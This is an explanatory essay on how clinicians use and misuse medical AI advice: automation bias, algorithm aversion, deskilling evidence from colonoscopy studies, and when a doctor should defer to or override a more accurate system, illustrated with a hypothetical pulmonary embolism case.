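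Overreliance on incorrect advice may not be specific to machines. Sánchez cites an experiment in which the same incorrect advice reduced physicians' accuracy about equally whether it came from an AI system or a human expert.

### Rejecting right advice

Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey coined the term "algorithm aversion" in a 2015 paper. People who had watched an algorithm make forecasts were less willing to rely on it than people who had not, even if they had seen it outperform a human forecaster. They lost confidence in the algorithm more quickly than in a person who made the same mistake. Medical Economics, summarizing the *JAMA* essay by Emanuel and colleagues, reports that about 75% of studies on the topic find this aversion and that it is strongest among highly trained experts, including physicians.

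Aversion may also help explain why the Kenyan clinical officers so rarely followed the AI's warnings in full, although experts judged most of the warnings sound. Some officers may have had good reasons, such as a patient who couldn't afford a test.

Clinicians can learn to ignore alerts even when the AI is very accurate overall. Suppose that an AI checks 10,000 patients for a disease that 1% of them have, and that it is right about 95% of the sick patients and 95% of the healthy ones:

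| | Has the disease | Does not have it | Share of these outputs that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert | 95 | 495 | 16% |
| No alert | 5 | 9,405 | 99.9% |

The AI is right 95% of the time, but five out of six of its alerts are false. A nurse who works with it for a month will learn that most alerts are false and that patients who don't trigger one are almost always safe. That experience may lead her both to dismiss one of the 95 true alerts, which looks like algorithm aversion, and to skip examining one of the five patients the AI missed, which looks like automation bias.

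Real systems can be much worse than this. Sánchez describes an independent test of the Epic Sepsis Model, a commercial warning system that hundreds of US hospitals had installed. Across 38,455 hospital stays, it missed two thirds of sepsis cases, and about 88% of its alerts were false. Staff who ignored its alerts were probably right most of the time, but they might carry the habit over to a better system.

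### Why the same staff do both

Jackson, Brown and colleagues (2026), in *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine*, reviewed 45 studies and found that experienced clinicians may gain less from AI than inexperienced ones, though the results were inconsistent. Experts have better grounds for trusting their own judgement, and that trust protects them from some of the AI's mistakes but also makes them more likely to reject its advice when it is correct.

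The timing of the advice also affects how doctors use it. A doctor who sees the AI's answer first may look for evidence that supports it. If she has already made a diagnosis, she may defend it, and the earlier experiments found that doctors often stuck to their first answer when it was wrong. Sticking to a wrong answer is especially dangerous when the AI makes the same mistake. *Beyond Algorithmic Oversight* (Omeljančiuk, Peičius and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate by Rosenbacke and colleagues that such "false confirmation" affects between 5% and 30% of clinical decisions, depending on how accurate the doctor and the AI are. Because the doctor and the AI agree in these cases, a log of disagreements would not include them.

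Time pressure could make clinicians more or less likely to accept a machine's advice. *SimClinician* (Cenacchi, Cao and Richards, 2025) cites evidence that physicians under heavy mental load are more likely to reject an algorithm's advice. That makes sense for a pop-up that a doctor can close with one click. But if accepting takes one click and rejecting requires a written justification, a doctor in a hurry will probably accept. In the paper's own experiment, an extra confirmation step raised acceptance by 23%, but the clinicians were simulated, and their programming turned some of their weaker overrides into acceptances, so the result doesn't show how time pressure affects real clinicians.

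Yan, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic AI Enhances Physician Trust in Clinical Decision Making*, tried to measure two mistakes, over-reliance on AI and aversion to it. Three US physicians evaluated answers to 315 exam-style cases with images. The answers came from the older GPT-4o, OpenAI's o3 without tools, and o3 working as an agent that could search guidelines and use other tools. Yan and colleagues report 23.9% over-reliance on the agent and 4.6% aversion to it.

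The two percentages have different denominators. The agent was right in only 34.9% of cases, or about 110 of the 315. Physicians over-relied on it by trusting 49 of its roughly 205 wrong answers, and showed aversion by distrusting five of its roughly 110 right ones. The percentages therefore don't mean that physicians over-rely on AI in a quarter of all cases, or five times as often as they unfairly reject it.

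Yan and colleagues also used "trusted" in an unusual sense. The physicians ranked the three answers by how willing they would be to adopt them, and a first place counted as trust, so one answer had to be "trusted" even if all three were wrong. Ranking at random would have put a third of the agent's wrong answers first, so the physicians' 23.9% is better than chance. They also put about 95% of its right answers first, which suggests that they were fairly good at telling which answers were sound. The study reveals little about supervising a machine that is usually right, because the agent was usually wrong and the physicians weren't asked to make a diagnosis and then decide whether to change it.

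### Does working with AI erode skill?

The most direct evidence of deskilling comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor inspects the bowel with a camera. Doctors look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. The standard measure of quality is the adenoma detection rate, the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one. AI can help by drawing a box around possible growths on the screen.

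*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) covers four Polish centres that introduced AI software in late 2021 and then used it on some days but not others. It compares colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before the introduction with those done without AI in the three months after. The 19 doctors had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. They found adenomas in 28.4% of 795 examinations before and 22.4% of 648 after, a drop of six percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

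The study didn't randomly assign doctors to work with or without AI, so something else may have changed that winter. Patients in the second period were slightly younger, which would lower detection, but more of them were men, which would raise it. After adjustment for age and sex, the odds of finding an adenoma were still 31% lower. Doctors found about six advanced adenomas, the most worrying kind, per 100 examinations in both periods. They found cancer in six patients before and eight after. These numbers are too small to rule out harm, but they don't suggest that doctors were missing many more dangerous growths.

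Three months is also a very short time in which to lose a skill built up over decades, so the doctors may have changed how they looked at the screen without losing the ability to spot growths. In a published response, Levartovsky and Kopylov cite eye-tracking research in which AI reduced how far doctors' eyes travelled across the screen, and they suggest that doctors start waiting for the AI's boxes to appear. van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025), in a letter with the same title as the study, call the change "skill reallocation". They argue that doctors may pay less attention to spotting growths and more to exposing the whole bowel wall or deciding what to do next, and that this becomes unsafe only if hospitals let the skills needed without AI disappear.

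Budzyń and colleagues replied that their study was meant to generate hypotheses. They also suggested that many randomised trials may exaggerate the benefit of AI, because the doctors in them use AI for some patients and work unaided for others, and using AI may make their unaided work worse.

A Norwegian trial found no lasting loss of skill. The trial, reported in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026), followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after their use of AI. The table shows how often they found a polyp of at least 5 mm.

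| | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven inexperienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

Only the inexperienced doctors' improvement with AI was statistically significant. Pedersen and colleagues point out that when the Polish doctors' unaided performance fell, they were still using AI on other days, whereas the Norwegians had stopped using it. The Polish decline might therefore be real but temporary. The experienced Norwegians also found no more polyps with AI than without it, so they may never have relied on it enough to lose anything.

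The Norwegian results do not rule out a modest loss. For experienced doctors, the odds of finding a polyp were 7% lower after AI than before, with a confidence interval from 24% lower to 12% higher. These figures were not adjusted for differences between patients. The study also counted polyps that doctors had measured by eye, which is less reliable than a laboratory diagnosis of adenoma. Pedersen and colleagues mention another study by Okumura and colleagues in which unaided detection did not decline over three years of AI use, but gains from ordinary experience over that time could have hidden a loss.

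A temporary drop in attention seems more likely than a lasting loss of skill, at least for experienced doctors in this one procedure. There is far less evidence about diagnosis. In July and August 2026, Sánchez searched for direct evidence of deskilling and found only the Polish study.

### Trainees who start with AI

Trainees' fears about never-skilling are well documented, but hardly anyone has measured whether it happens. The inexperienced doctors in Norway had each done at least 100 colonoscopies before the study, so they had already learned the basics without AI. They improved while using it, but there was no clear sign afterwards that it had helped or hindered their learning. Three of the seven did 25 or fewer examinations in the final phase, which is too few to say much about them.

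A proper test would randomly assign beginners to learn with AI from their first day or only after reaching a certain standard without it. Both groups would then work unaided on the same cases. For diagnosis, researchers would have to start with medical students. *Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI* (2026), which describes a pilot exercise for second-year students, notes that little research has examined automation bias at that stage.

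Bainbridge noted in 1983 that the people supervising automated plants had once run them by hand, and she warned that later generations could not be expected to have the same skills. Today's senior doctors are in a similar position, because they learned to diagnose before AI could do it. If they supervise AI well now, that is weak evidence that their successors will in 20 years.

Some lost skills may not matter. In Tanner (2026), *Will AI make doctors better—or make them less skilled?*, the surgeon Nabil Chehade recalls worrying that young surgeons trained in keyhole and robotic surgery would not know how to open the abdomen if something went wrong. Fifteen or 20 years later, he says, surgeons could handle many of those complications without opening it. This is encouraging, but surgeons who use robots are still practising surgery, while a doctor who approves an AI's diagnosis may not be practising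 diagnosis.

### What helps

In a 2021 experiment with members of the public, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos found that designs that made people think before accepting an AI's advice reduced over-reliance more than simple explanations did, though people liked the most effective designs least. Clinical results are less promising. Everett and colleagues found no significant overall benefit from having doctors answer before seeing the AI's advice, and the heart-sound experiment found that answering first gave no protection when the AI was wrong. Writing down an answer also can't protect a doctor from false confirmation, where the AI agrees with a wrong answer she has already written. Answering first may still be useful practice for trainees, but no trial described here tested that.

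Doctors often ask for the reasons behind an AI's recommendations. Jackson and colleagues found that explanations can raise clinicians' trust, but can also lead them to trust incorrect recommendations too much. According to Omeljančiuk and colleagues, explanations don't meaningfully reduce false confirmation.

*When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* (Lack, Tikhomirov and colleagues, 2026) applies this worry to language models that display their reasoning step by step. The researchers argue that the displayed reasoning makes the model look like a thinking person, even though it may not reflect how the model reached its answer. They argue that people then defer to the model because of AI's reputation for superior ability. They cite a study in which some participants saw an explanation that contradicted known medical facts and concluded that "the model must know something I don't". They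 recommend against asking models to give users reasons at all.

The paper makes a conceptual argument and reports no experiment of its own. It cites research that complicates its case, in which experienced physicians resisted wrong advice better than lay people when both saw explanations. Researchers could test the argument by showing doctors the same mix of right and wrong answers with and without the reasoning. If seeing the reasoning led doctors to accept more of both, it would merely be persuasive. If it led them to accept more right answers and fewer wrong ones, hiding it would do harm.

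Discouraging all reasons seems too sweeping, because some are easy to check. In one of Yan and colleagues' cases, the agent found a guideline warning against a heart drug for people with asthma and recommended a different drug. A doctor can look up that guideline and confirm that her patient has asthma. She can do little with a fluent paragraph about why the diagnosis is likely, except decide whether she finds it convincing.

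**Showing uncertainty** has the best experimental support of the four. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* reports a randomised trial in which 72 physicians with AI training worked on six written cases with optional advice from ChatGPT-5.1. Three of the recommendations contained deliberate, serious errors. Half of the physicians also saw the model's accuracy on a benchmark, along with numerical and traffic-light ratings of each recommendation's reliability. They scored 7.6 points higher than the others, with a confidence interval from 1.4 to 13.9.

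The ratings came from three other language models, so the trial was partly a test of using AI to check AI. Those models may be better at spotting errors planted by a researcher than errors a language model makes naturally, especially if they tend to make the same errors themselves. Half of the recommendations were wrong, which gave the lights far more chances to help than they would have with a good system. Because the physicians saw both kinds of warning, we can't tell from the trial which one worked. Still, the idea fits the problem well, because a busy doctor can see which answers deserve a careful check.

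Van de Sande and colleagues recommend scheduling periods of work or simulation without AI, and Levartovsky and Kopylov recommend similar sessions for trainees. Airlines have a similar worry about pilots' manual flying. But the Polish doctors already had plenty of practice without AI, since it was off for almost half of the examinations analysed after its introduction, and their detection rate in those examinations still fell. Switching the software off is probably not enough unless doctors also get feedback on what they miss.

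Hospitals are starting to act before this evidence is available. *Hospitals face a new AI dilemma* (Diaz, 2026) reports that they are adding safeguards to preserve physicians' skills and independent judgement. Banner Health, a US hospital system, examines every AI tool before it reaches trainees, according to *The AI blind spot reckoning in academic medicine* (Dyrda, 2026). "When the AI is not there, everybody is uncomfortable," Eric Poon, chief health information officer at Duke Health, told the meeting that Tanner covered. He is still asking which skills clinicians need to keep.

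A hospital could at least find out whether it has a problem by tracking performance with and without AI separately, as Van de Sande and colleagues suggest. That would be fairly easy in colonoscopy, where many clinics already record detection rates. In diagnosis, a hospital would have to give its doctors test cases without AI from time to time, starting before they had all grown used to working with it.

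## When should a clinician defer to a more accurate machine?

A clinician should usually accept an AI's answer to a factual question, such as whether a scan shows a clot, if the AI has a better record than she does on similar patients, unless she knows something specific that it has not taken into account. The AI's accuracy is a much weaker reason to follow its treatment recommendations, because the right treatment also depends on which risks the patient would rather take. Philosophers and medical organisations have mostly proposed simpler rules, under which the clinician defers to the AI, overrules it or calls a colleague.

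### A small clot in the lung

*The Ethics and Epistemology of Clinician-AI Disagreement in Medicine* (Pozzi, Sand and Jongsma, 2026) tests these rules on an invented case drafted with help from clinical experts. A 75-year-old with chronic kidney disease and a history of gut bleeding arrives at an emergency department with sudden shortness of breath, mild chest pain and a fast heartbeat. A CT scan shows a small pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in one of the lung's minor arteries.

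Doctors usually treat these clots with anticoagulants (blood thinners), since up to 30% of patients with an untreated embolism die. But anticoagulants can cause serious bleeding, and a clot this small may not need treatment, especially in someone who bleeds easily. The evidence is mixed, and the guidelines leave the choice to the doctor.

PE-TER, an AI system the hospital has used for more than five years, recommends a full dose of anticoagulants. Dr Parker, an experienced clinician, would give no drug and watch the patient closely. The patient seems stable and, after bad experiences, is worried about taking anticoagulants.

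PE-TER is also imaginary, and Pozzi and colleagues assume that it performs about as well as human clinicians. Their case is therefore easier than one in which the machine is more accurate. In a harder version, the hospital's records would show that patients like this one do better when doctors follow PE-TER than when they don't.

### Following the better source

Bjerring and Busch give the main argument for deference in *Artificial intelligence and patient-centered decision making* (2021). They argue that a general practitioner who is unsure how to read an MRI scan should adopt the opinion of an MRI expert, because the expert knows more, makes fewer mistakes and predicts better. If an AI outperforms the expert in all these respects, she should treat its answer as she expects the general practitioner to treat hers. Bjerring and Busch call this an epistemic obligation, a duty about what to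 believe.

The obligation holds only if everything else is equal. In a footnote, Bjerring and Busch say a doctor might be excused from it if she has practical know-how that nobody can encode in software, or if the patient has a right to refuse AI-assisted care. They set both possibilities aside and assume a future system that has more information than any human expert.

Bjerring and Busch also think that honouring the obligation would damage patient-centred medicine, in which doctor and patient share information and decide together what to do. If the doctor follows a system whose workings nobody can understand, she can't explain why it recommends a treatment, and the patient can't weigh the reasons against their own priorities. Bjerring and Busch don't try to resolve this conflict, so they aren't telling doctors to obey the software.

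Thomas Grote and Philipp Berens made a milder case for deferring in 2020. Their example is a dermatologist and an algorithm that classify a skin lesion differently and are about equally confident. *The Deception of Certainty* explains that they treat this as "peer disagreement", a dispute between two equally competent parties. Pozzi and colleagues report that Grote and Berens think deferring "would seem like a reasonable choice", because developers have probably trained and validated the algorithm on the opinions of several experts. On this view, the dermatologist is one doctor disagreeing with a panel. The argument is decent if a panel did label the images, although the algorithm will also have learned the panel's mistakes.

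In the original clot case, Bjerring and Busch's argument gives Dr Parker no reason to defer, because PE-TER is only as accurate as she is. Grote and Berens's argument slightly favours the full dose. In the harder version of the case, both arguments favour the full dose unless Dr Parker has a good reason to depart from it.

Pozzi and colleagues object that this puts the burden of proof on the doctor and treats her trained eye as second-rate evidence. But if the AI really has the better record, it seems right for the doctor to bear that burden. They also object that researchers often inflate claims about AI outperforming doctors. This objection is now much weaker for diagnosis from written information, since language models have beaten doctors in most recent comparisons. It remains strong for a choice like Dr Parker's, because there is very little evidence that patients do better when software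 chooses the treatment.

### Keeping the last word

Official bodies mostly want a human to have the final say. Pozzi and colleagues collect several of their statements:

- The World Health Organization's 2021 guidance calls for clinicians to be able to override an AI system's decisions.
- Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires that the people overseeing a high-risk system can "disregard, override or reverse" its output, or decide not to use it at all.
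- The American Medical Association (AMA) recommended in 2024 that, with few exceptions, medical decisions should have a human in the loop who can intervene.

In June 2026 the AMA adopted further policies that describe AI as an assistive tool and reject its use as an autonomous decision-maker. According to the Texas Medical Association's *AI Coverage Decisions Need Physician Review, New AMA Policies Assert*, the policy covers tools for diagnosis and prescribing, among other functions, and calls for them to work under the treating physician's direction. In a passage about insurers that use algorithms to refuse payment, the AMA's *With AI increasingly part of care, transparency and quality are musts* says the association's human-in-the-loop policy ensures that a physician makes the final decision.

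The American College of Physicians, which represents specialists in internal medicine, published an ethics paper in August 2026. The College's *New ACP paper addresses ethical use of AI in medical practice* (2026) says that AI should augment clinical decisions and preserve physicians' judgement. RheumNow quotes the paper's position that AI should "respect and promote — not replace — physician-independent clinical judgment". Psychiatric Times' *Ethics and AI Use in Medical Practice* (2026) summarises the position as saying that physicians should use that judgement "rather than defer entirely to an AI output".

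Many ethicists defend the same position under the name "meaningful human control". The phrase comes from debates about automated weapons, where it means that people should stay in control of important decisions and so remain morally responsible for them. Omeljančiuk and colleagues want it in medicine too, and their requirements include giving priority to clinical judgement and banning forced automation. But they accept that a doctor who, without justification, refuses a tool proven to reduce errors has failed in her professional responsibility.

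That concession shows how little these positions conflict with Bjerring and Busch. The epistemic obligation concerns what a doctor should believe, so it is compatible with Article 14, which concerns who can decide. A doctor with full authority to reject the AI's answer can still accept it, as she does with a radiologist's report. The College comes closest to disagreeing, because it wants the doctor's judgement to be independent, but even the summary's "entirely" leaves room for some deference.

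For the same reason, a right to overrule the AI doesn't help Dr Parker choose. She is allowed to withhold the anticoagulant, but she wants to know whether she should. Pozzi and colleagues criticise guidelines that tell people to overrule AI "when necessary" without explaining when that is. Under such guidelines, a doctor who dislikes algorithms could reject a reliable system and still comply. They found little research on patients harmed by such rejections, so they cite a 2015 accident at Alton Towers, a theme park in England, where staff overrode a computerised safety system on the Smiler rollercoaster and five people were seriously injured.

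In interviews for *Ethically aligning a cardiovascular AI-DSS to exclude coronary artery disease*, several cardiologists and patients thought professionals should always check the AI's results and overrule them when needed. The paper warns that doctors who do this may be too confident in their own expertise. Some of the cardiologists said they would rely on the system if it confirmed what they already thought, but a doctor who follows the AI only when it agrees with her will make the same decisions she would have made without it.

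The best argument for giving doctors the final say is accountability. A doctor, unlike software, can explain herself to the patient and accept blame if treatment goes wrong. This is a good reason to have a doctor decide, but it doesn't make her diagnosis any more likely to be right.

### Calling another doctor

Hendrik Kempt and Saskia Nagel proposed a "rule of disagreement" in 2022. Under this rule, a physician must get a second opinion from another physician if an AI system's diagnosis contradicts her first one. Two doctors can give each other reasons, learn from the exchange and share responsibility for the result. Kempt and Nagel think a doctor and an AI can't do these things as equals.

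Pozzi and colleagues extend the rule to treatment and find two problems with it in the clot case. Treatment for an embolism works only if it starts promptly, so waiting for a colleague could harm the patient. The colleague might also recommend a third option, such as a clot-dissolving drug, which would leave Dr Parker with more disagreement than before.

The objection about delay seems overstated for this patient, who is stable and whose doctor wants to wait and watch anyway. Calling a specialist would take a few minutes. Delay would matter far more for a collapsing patient or in a small hospital at night.

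On a yes-or-no question, the second doctor breaks the tie, so the rule amounts to the majority vote described earlier, which can be slightly less accurate than a very accurate AI alone. The earlier calculation also assumed that the doctors judged independently. Kempt and Nagel value the second opinion because the doctors talk to each other, but a colleague who has just heard Dr Parker's reasons is more likely to repeat her mistake. It would be safer for the colleague to assess the case before discussing it with her.

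The rule also does not address false confirmation, where the doctor and the AI agree on a wrong answer. Karin Jongsma and Martin Sand raised this objection in 2022. If the AI is right 90% of the time, the doctor is right 80% of the time, and their errors are unrelated, this will happen in 2% of cases, and nobody will check them. The true figure would probably be higher, because doctors and AI often get the same cases wrong.

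Cardiologists surveyed for *Alignment Between Cardiologists and AI-Driven Diagnostic Systems* said that if AI contradicted their view on whether a patient had coronary artery disease, they would most often order further investigations. Many would also consult a colleague or review the patient's records. More tests make sense if they can settle the question, and they avoid a dispute over whom to believe. But tests cost money and can carry risks, so it is a poor policy to order them every time a clinician disagrees with a system that is usually right.

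### Finding out what the disagreement is about

Pozzi and colleagues suggest that the doctor first work out what she and the AI disagree about, rather than follow a standard procedure for all disagreements. In the clot case, the disagreement could be about at least three things. The responses in the last column go a little beyond what Pozzi and colleagues suggest.

| Source of disagreement | In the clot case | What Dr Parker could do |
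|---|---|---|
| The evidence each has | PE-TER relied mainly on the scan, while she has also seen the patient | Check what PE-TER had and supply what it lacked |
| How much weight to give a risk | Both know about the earlier bleeding but differ on how dangerous it makes treatment | Look for results from similar patients, or ask a specialist |
| Values | The full dose guards against another clot, and monitoring guards against a bleed | Ask which of the two the patient fears more |

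On this view, the AI's output is one more piece of evidence. Pozzi and colleagues contrast this with the philosopher Arnon Keren's strict idea of epistemic authority, on which an authority's opinion gives others a reason to disregard the rest of their evidence. They think neither the AI nor the doctor should have that status. A disagreement can then be useful because it prompts the doctor to reconsider. Dr Parker might, for example, settle on a short course of anticoagulants, which carries less risk of bleeding than the full dose.

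Asking why a disagreement arose is clearly better than applying one rule to every case. But one can defend deference without Keren's strict notion. If PE-TER has a much better record than Dr Parker, its output is strong evidence, and she may have to follow it simply because it outweighs her own evidence.

The short course is also not obviously wise. If the clot is harmless, the short course exposes the patient to a risk of bleeding for no benefit, and if the clot is dangerous, it may give too little protection. A compromise between two opinions isn't automatically good, though it can be a sensible hedge when nobody knows which is right.

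When a doctor and an AI disagree about a diagnosis, there is often no middle answer between theirs. Pozzi and Jongsma, in *Embracing Human-AI Disagreement in Medicine*, describe a 68-year-old whose symptoms could mean either a severe heart condition or a less urgent gut problem. If the doctor and AI disagreed about that patient, the doctor should investigate the heart first, whichever of them suspected it, because missing a heart condition would be much worse than missing a gut problem.

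The proposal also leaves Dr Parker with the final decision. Pozzi and colleagues complain that official guidelines are vague about when to overrule the AI, but they themselves advise taking its output into account "depending on context" and leave more explicit criteria to future research. A doctor needs at least a rough idea of how good her reasons must be to overrule a more accurate system.

### Broken legs

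The psychologist Paul Meehl studied this problem long before medical AI. *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction* (1954) compared clinicians' predictions with those of simple statistical formulas and found that the formulas usually did at least as well. Meehl also described a case in which anyone should ignore the formula. It gives a 90% chance that a certain professor will go to the cinema tonight, but you know that he has just broken his leg, so the formula's good record on other evenings is no reason to expect him there.

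A broken leg is an unusually good reason to override the formula. Nobody doubts that the leg is broken or that it will keep the professor at home, and the formula left it out only because broken legs are so rare. Most clinical hunches are much weaker reasons.

The more accurate the AI is relative to the doctor, the stronger her reason for overriding it must be. Suppose she is right 75% of the time on a yes-or-no question, and her errors are unrelated to the AI's. If the two disagree and she then learns a fact the AI hasn't seen, she should keep her own answer only if that fact is sufficiently more likely when the AI is wrong than when it is right.

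| AI's accuracy | Share of disagreements in which the AI is right | How many times likelier the fact must be if the AI is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 57% | 1.3 |
| 90% | 75% | 3 |
| 95% | 86% | 6.3 |
| 99% | 97% | 33 |

The last column shows the odds that the AI is right when the two disagree. These are *a*(1 − *d*) to *d*(1 − *a*), where *a* is the AI's accuracy and *d* is the doctor's. With a 90%-accurate AI and a 75%-accurate doctor, the odds are 0.225 to 0.075, or three to one, so the new fact must favor the doctor's answer by more than three to one to justify overriding the AI. The impression that a patient looks well might be reason enough to reject a mediocre system's answer, but it would rarely be enough against a system that is right 99% of the time. A broken leg would be reason enough in every row of the table.

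A doctor should therefore start from the machine's average accuracy even in a single case, but it has to be the average for patients like hers. In the clot case, Pozzi and colleagues suppose at one point that PE-TER compared the patient with others who were stable and generally healthy, whereas this patient is 75 and has kidney disease and a history of gut bleeding. If that is how PE-TER reached its recommendation, Dr Parker has found a broken leg and should reject the recommendation outright. If PE-TER did allow for the bleeding, as it is supposed to, she can't count the bleeding against the recommendation a second time.

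Doctors' extra information can narrow an AI's lead. Bjerring and Busch cite a 2018 study of retinal scans in which an AI made the wrong referral recommendation 5.5% of the time, compared with 6.7% and 6.8% for the two best specialists. They note that the gap between the AI and clinicians shrank considerably when the clinicians also had the patient histories and notes they normally use. The review *AI-enhanced oncology MDT 2.0* found several studies in which cancer teams overruled an AI's guideline-based advice for legitimate reasons that were missing from its input, such as a patient's other illnesses or a bad reaction to an earlier treatment.

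In *Clinical Versus Actuarial Judgment* (1989), Robyn Dawes, David Faust and Meehl reviewed the evidence and concluded that clinicians who are free to depart from a formula find too many exceptions, so their wrong changes outnumber their right ones. In one study they describe, a statistical rule identified progressive brain dysfunction from intelligence tests with 83% accuracy. Experienced clinicians scored 58% on their own and 75% when they could see the rule's answer, so they would have been more accurate if they had always followed it.

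*Deep Learning–Assisted Diagnosis of Middle Ear Diseases in Otoendoscopy*, a recent study, supports the same conclusion. Clinicians made 1,300 assessments of images, and their first diagnosis differed from the AI's in 499. They switched to the AI's answer in 395 of these cases and were right 96% of the time. In the 104 cases where they rejected it, they were right only 32% of the time. Professors of otology (ear medicine) rejected the AI's answer more often than junior and senior residents did, but even they were right in only 11 of the 26 cases where they rejected it.

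These figures don't quite prove that the clinicians should always have accepted the AI's answer. There were more than two possible diagnoses, so the AI may also have been wrong in some of the 71 rejections that ended in a wrong diagnosis. Always accepting would have been better if the AI was right in more than 33 of the 104 rejected cases, which seems likely but doesn't follow from the clinicians' error rate.

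The bigger limitation is that neither study gave clinicians much chance to find a real broken leg. In the brain study they worked from the same test results as the rule, and in the ear study they assessed images. Both studies are good evidence against overriding an AI because you read the same information differently. But doctors who see patients in person will often know relevant facts the AI wasn't given, and the studies are only weak evidence against overriding it for that reason.

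So it matters which of these Dr Parker is doing, and she can often find out by giving PE-TER the missing fact. If she enters the history of bleeding and the recommendation changes, they no longer disagree. If it stays the same, her exception was probably weaker than she thought, provided the system can use that kind of information. With a language model, she should enter the fact but leave out her conclusion, because these models tend to move towards a diagnosis the doctor has suggested. Some things, such as how ill a person looks, are hard to type in, and for those she still has to rely on her judgement.

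In an opinion article reported by Sánchez, Sokol advises clinicians to record why they accepted or rejected an AI's recommendation, and to give a reason other than the fact that the system produced it. This is excellent advice for rejections, because a doctor who has to write down what makes her patient an exception will notice when she has nothing to write. But it could rule out deference altogether, since a doctor who defers accepts the answer because it came from a reliable source. It would be better to let her write that the system has a proven record on this question and that she knew of nothing unusual about the patient. The legal penalties for getting either decision wrong may push her towards whichever is easier to defend.

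### What accuracy can't settle

Dr Parker and PE-TER could work from the same facts and still recommend different treatments if they weighed clots and bleeds differently. Suppose, using invented figures, that over the next three months the full dose would lower the patient's risk of a dangerous clot from 4% to 1% and raise the risk of a major bleed from 2% to 6%. Among 100 such patients, treatment would prevent three clots and cause four bleeds. Treatment is therefore worthwhile only for a patient who considers a dangerous clot more than a third worse than a major bleed.

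A more accurate system would give better estimates of those four percentages, and Dr Parker should normally use them in place of her own. But it couldn't show her how much worse one outcome would be than the other for this patient. The patient's previous gut bleed and worry about the drug are a strong hint. Dr Parker can also ask the patient directly, although an AI might learn to predict what patients would say.

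Pozzi and colleagues add that both choices are cautious, since PE-TER's full dose avoids the risk of a worse clot and Dr Parker's monitoring avoids the risk of a bleed. Telling a doctor to put safety first would therefore not help her choose between them.

Omeljančiuk and colleagues make a similar division using three questions from the physician and philosopher Edmund Pellegrino: what can be wrong, what can be done, and what should be done for this patient. They argue that AI can help with the first two, but that the last requires practical wisdom about the patient's values and circumstances. They conclude that AI cannot be epistemically superior to human clinical reasoning. That doesn't follow, because a system could be much better than any doctor at finding out what is wrong and still have no standing to decide what should be done about it.

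Asking patients what they value is different from asking them to judge between the doctor and the software. *Medical negligence in the age of statistically superior AI* points out that patients can't reasonably settle a dispute between two authorities when they aren't equipped to assess either. A patient can't tell whether PE-TER or Dr Parker has the better estimate of the risk of bleeding. Dr Parker has to decide that as well as she can, then explain to the patient what might happen under each option and let the patient choose.

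This also removes some of the conflict that worried Bjerring and Busch. A patient can use a 6% risk of bleeding without knowing how the software calculated it, as long as its estimates have been accurate for similar people. Patients already use laboratory results this way. A recommendation of "full dose" is much harder to discuss, because somebody has already decided how bad a bleed is compared with a clot and built that judgement into the software. If hospitals want doctors to defer on facts and patients to choose by their own values, they should therefore prefer systems that report the risks of each option over systems that only name a treatment.

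Judgements of fact and value aren't always this easy to separate. A doctor who calls a risk "acceptable" makes both at once, and so does a developer who sets the threshold for an alert. But most disagreements have a part that later events could prove right or wrong, and deference is justified only on that part.

### Whom does the patient trust?

Even justified deference might take some of the trust out of patients' care. Hatherley (2020), in *Limits of trust in medical AI*, argues that patients can rely on an AI system but can't trust it, and uses two examples to show the difference. A burglar who has watched a homeowner leave at nine every Monday relies on her to do so again, but it would be odd to say he trusts her. A man with a chronic illness does trust the doctor who has looked after him for 15 years. He expects her to care about his interests, and she would deserve blame if she neglected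 them.

Hatherley discusses philosophical accounts on which trust requires the other party to have goodwill, or an obligation they can fail to meet. AI systems have no goodwill towards patients, and nobody can sensibly blame them. If doctors must align their judgements with a more accurate system, patients will in effect depend on the system, and mere reliance will replace part of the trust in the relationship. Hatherley accepts that little would change if AI remained a tool like a stethoscope, whose readings the doctor interprets for herself.

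The best-known opposing view comes from the cardiologist Eric Topol, who believes AI's greatest opportunity is to restore trust between patients and doctors by freeing doctors from clerical work and giving them more time with each patient. In a later thesis, *Data over dialogue*, Hatherley (2023) calls this vision misguided and expects AI to do these relationships more harm than good. Topol's prediction depends on hospitals letting doctors keep the time they save, and a hospital could just as easily use that time to book more patients.

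A better reply starts from Hatherley's own account of trust. If trusting a doctor means expecting her to act in your interests, it includes expecting her to use the most reliable answer she can get. Patients don't usually feel abandoned when their doctor accepts the report of a pathologist they will never meet. A doctor who set aside a more accurate diagnosis to keep the decision her own would breach the patient's trust by putting her standing before the patient's health. When she defers to a system on a fact, she has still chosen to rely on it for that question, and the patient can blame her if she chose carelessly.

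The comparison between software and a pathologist is weak in one respect, because a pathologist has goodwill, can be blamed, and can tell doctors what she saw. Patients would have little left to trust doctors with if doctors deferred to software on nearly everything, but doctors would only be going that far if they also let it settle questions of value or stopped looking for unusual facts it hadn't taken into account.

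Patient surveys give Hatherley limited support. In *Factors for Patient Trust and Acceptance of Medical Artificial Intelligence*, respondents chose between hypothetical visits. They were 18 percentage points more likely to choose a visit if it included a clinician, and 32 points more likely if it included an AI that performed above specialist level. An AI only as good as a general practitioner increased their reported trust more than a clinician's oversight did. Hatherley could answer that these people were calling reliance trust, and it is hard to distinguish the two in a survey. Still, the results suggest that many patients would not think less of a doctor for following a system that is better than she is.

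Dr Parker can also tell the patient what she is doing. In *Computer Says*, Starke, Drogt and Jongsma describe epistemic humility as a willingness to acknowledge the limits of one's knowledge and share them with others, without playing down one's expertise. In the harder version of the case, she might explain that the software estimates the risk of another clot better than she can, that she has checked that its data include the earlier bleeding, and that the choice between the two dangers is the patient's.

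## Can an employer make clinicians follow AI, or forbid them to use it?

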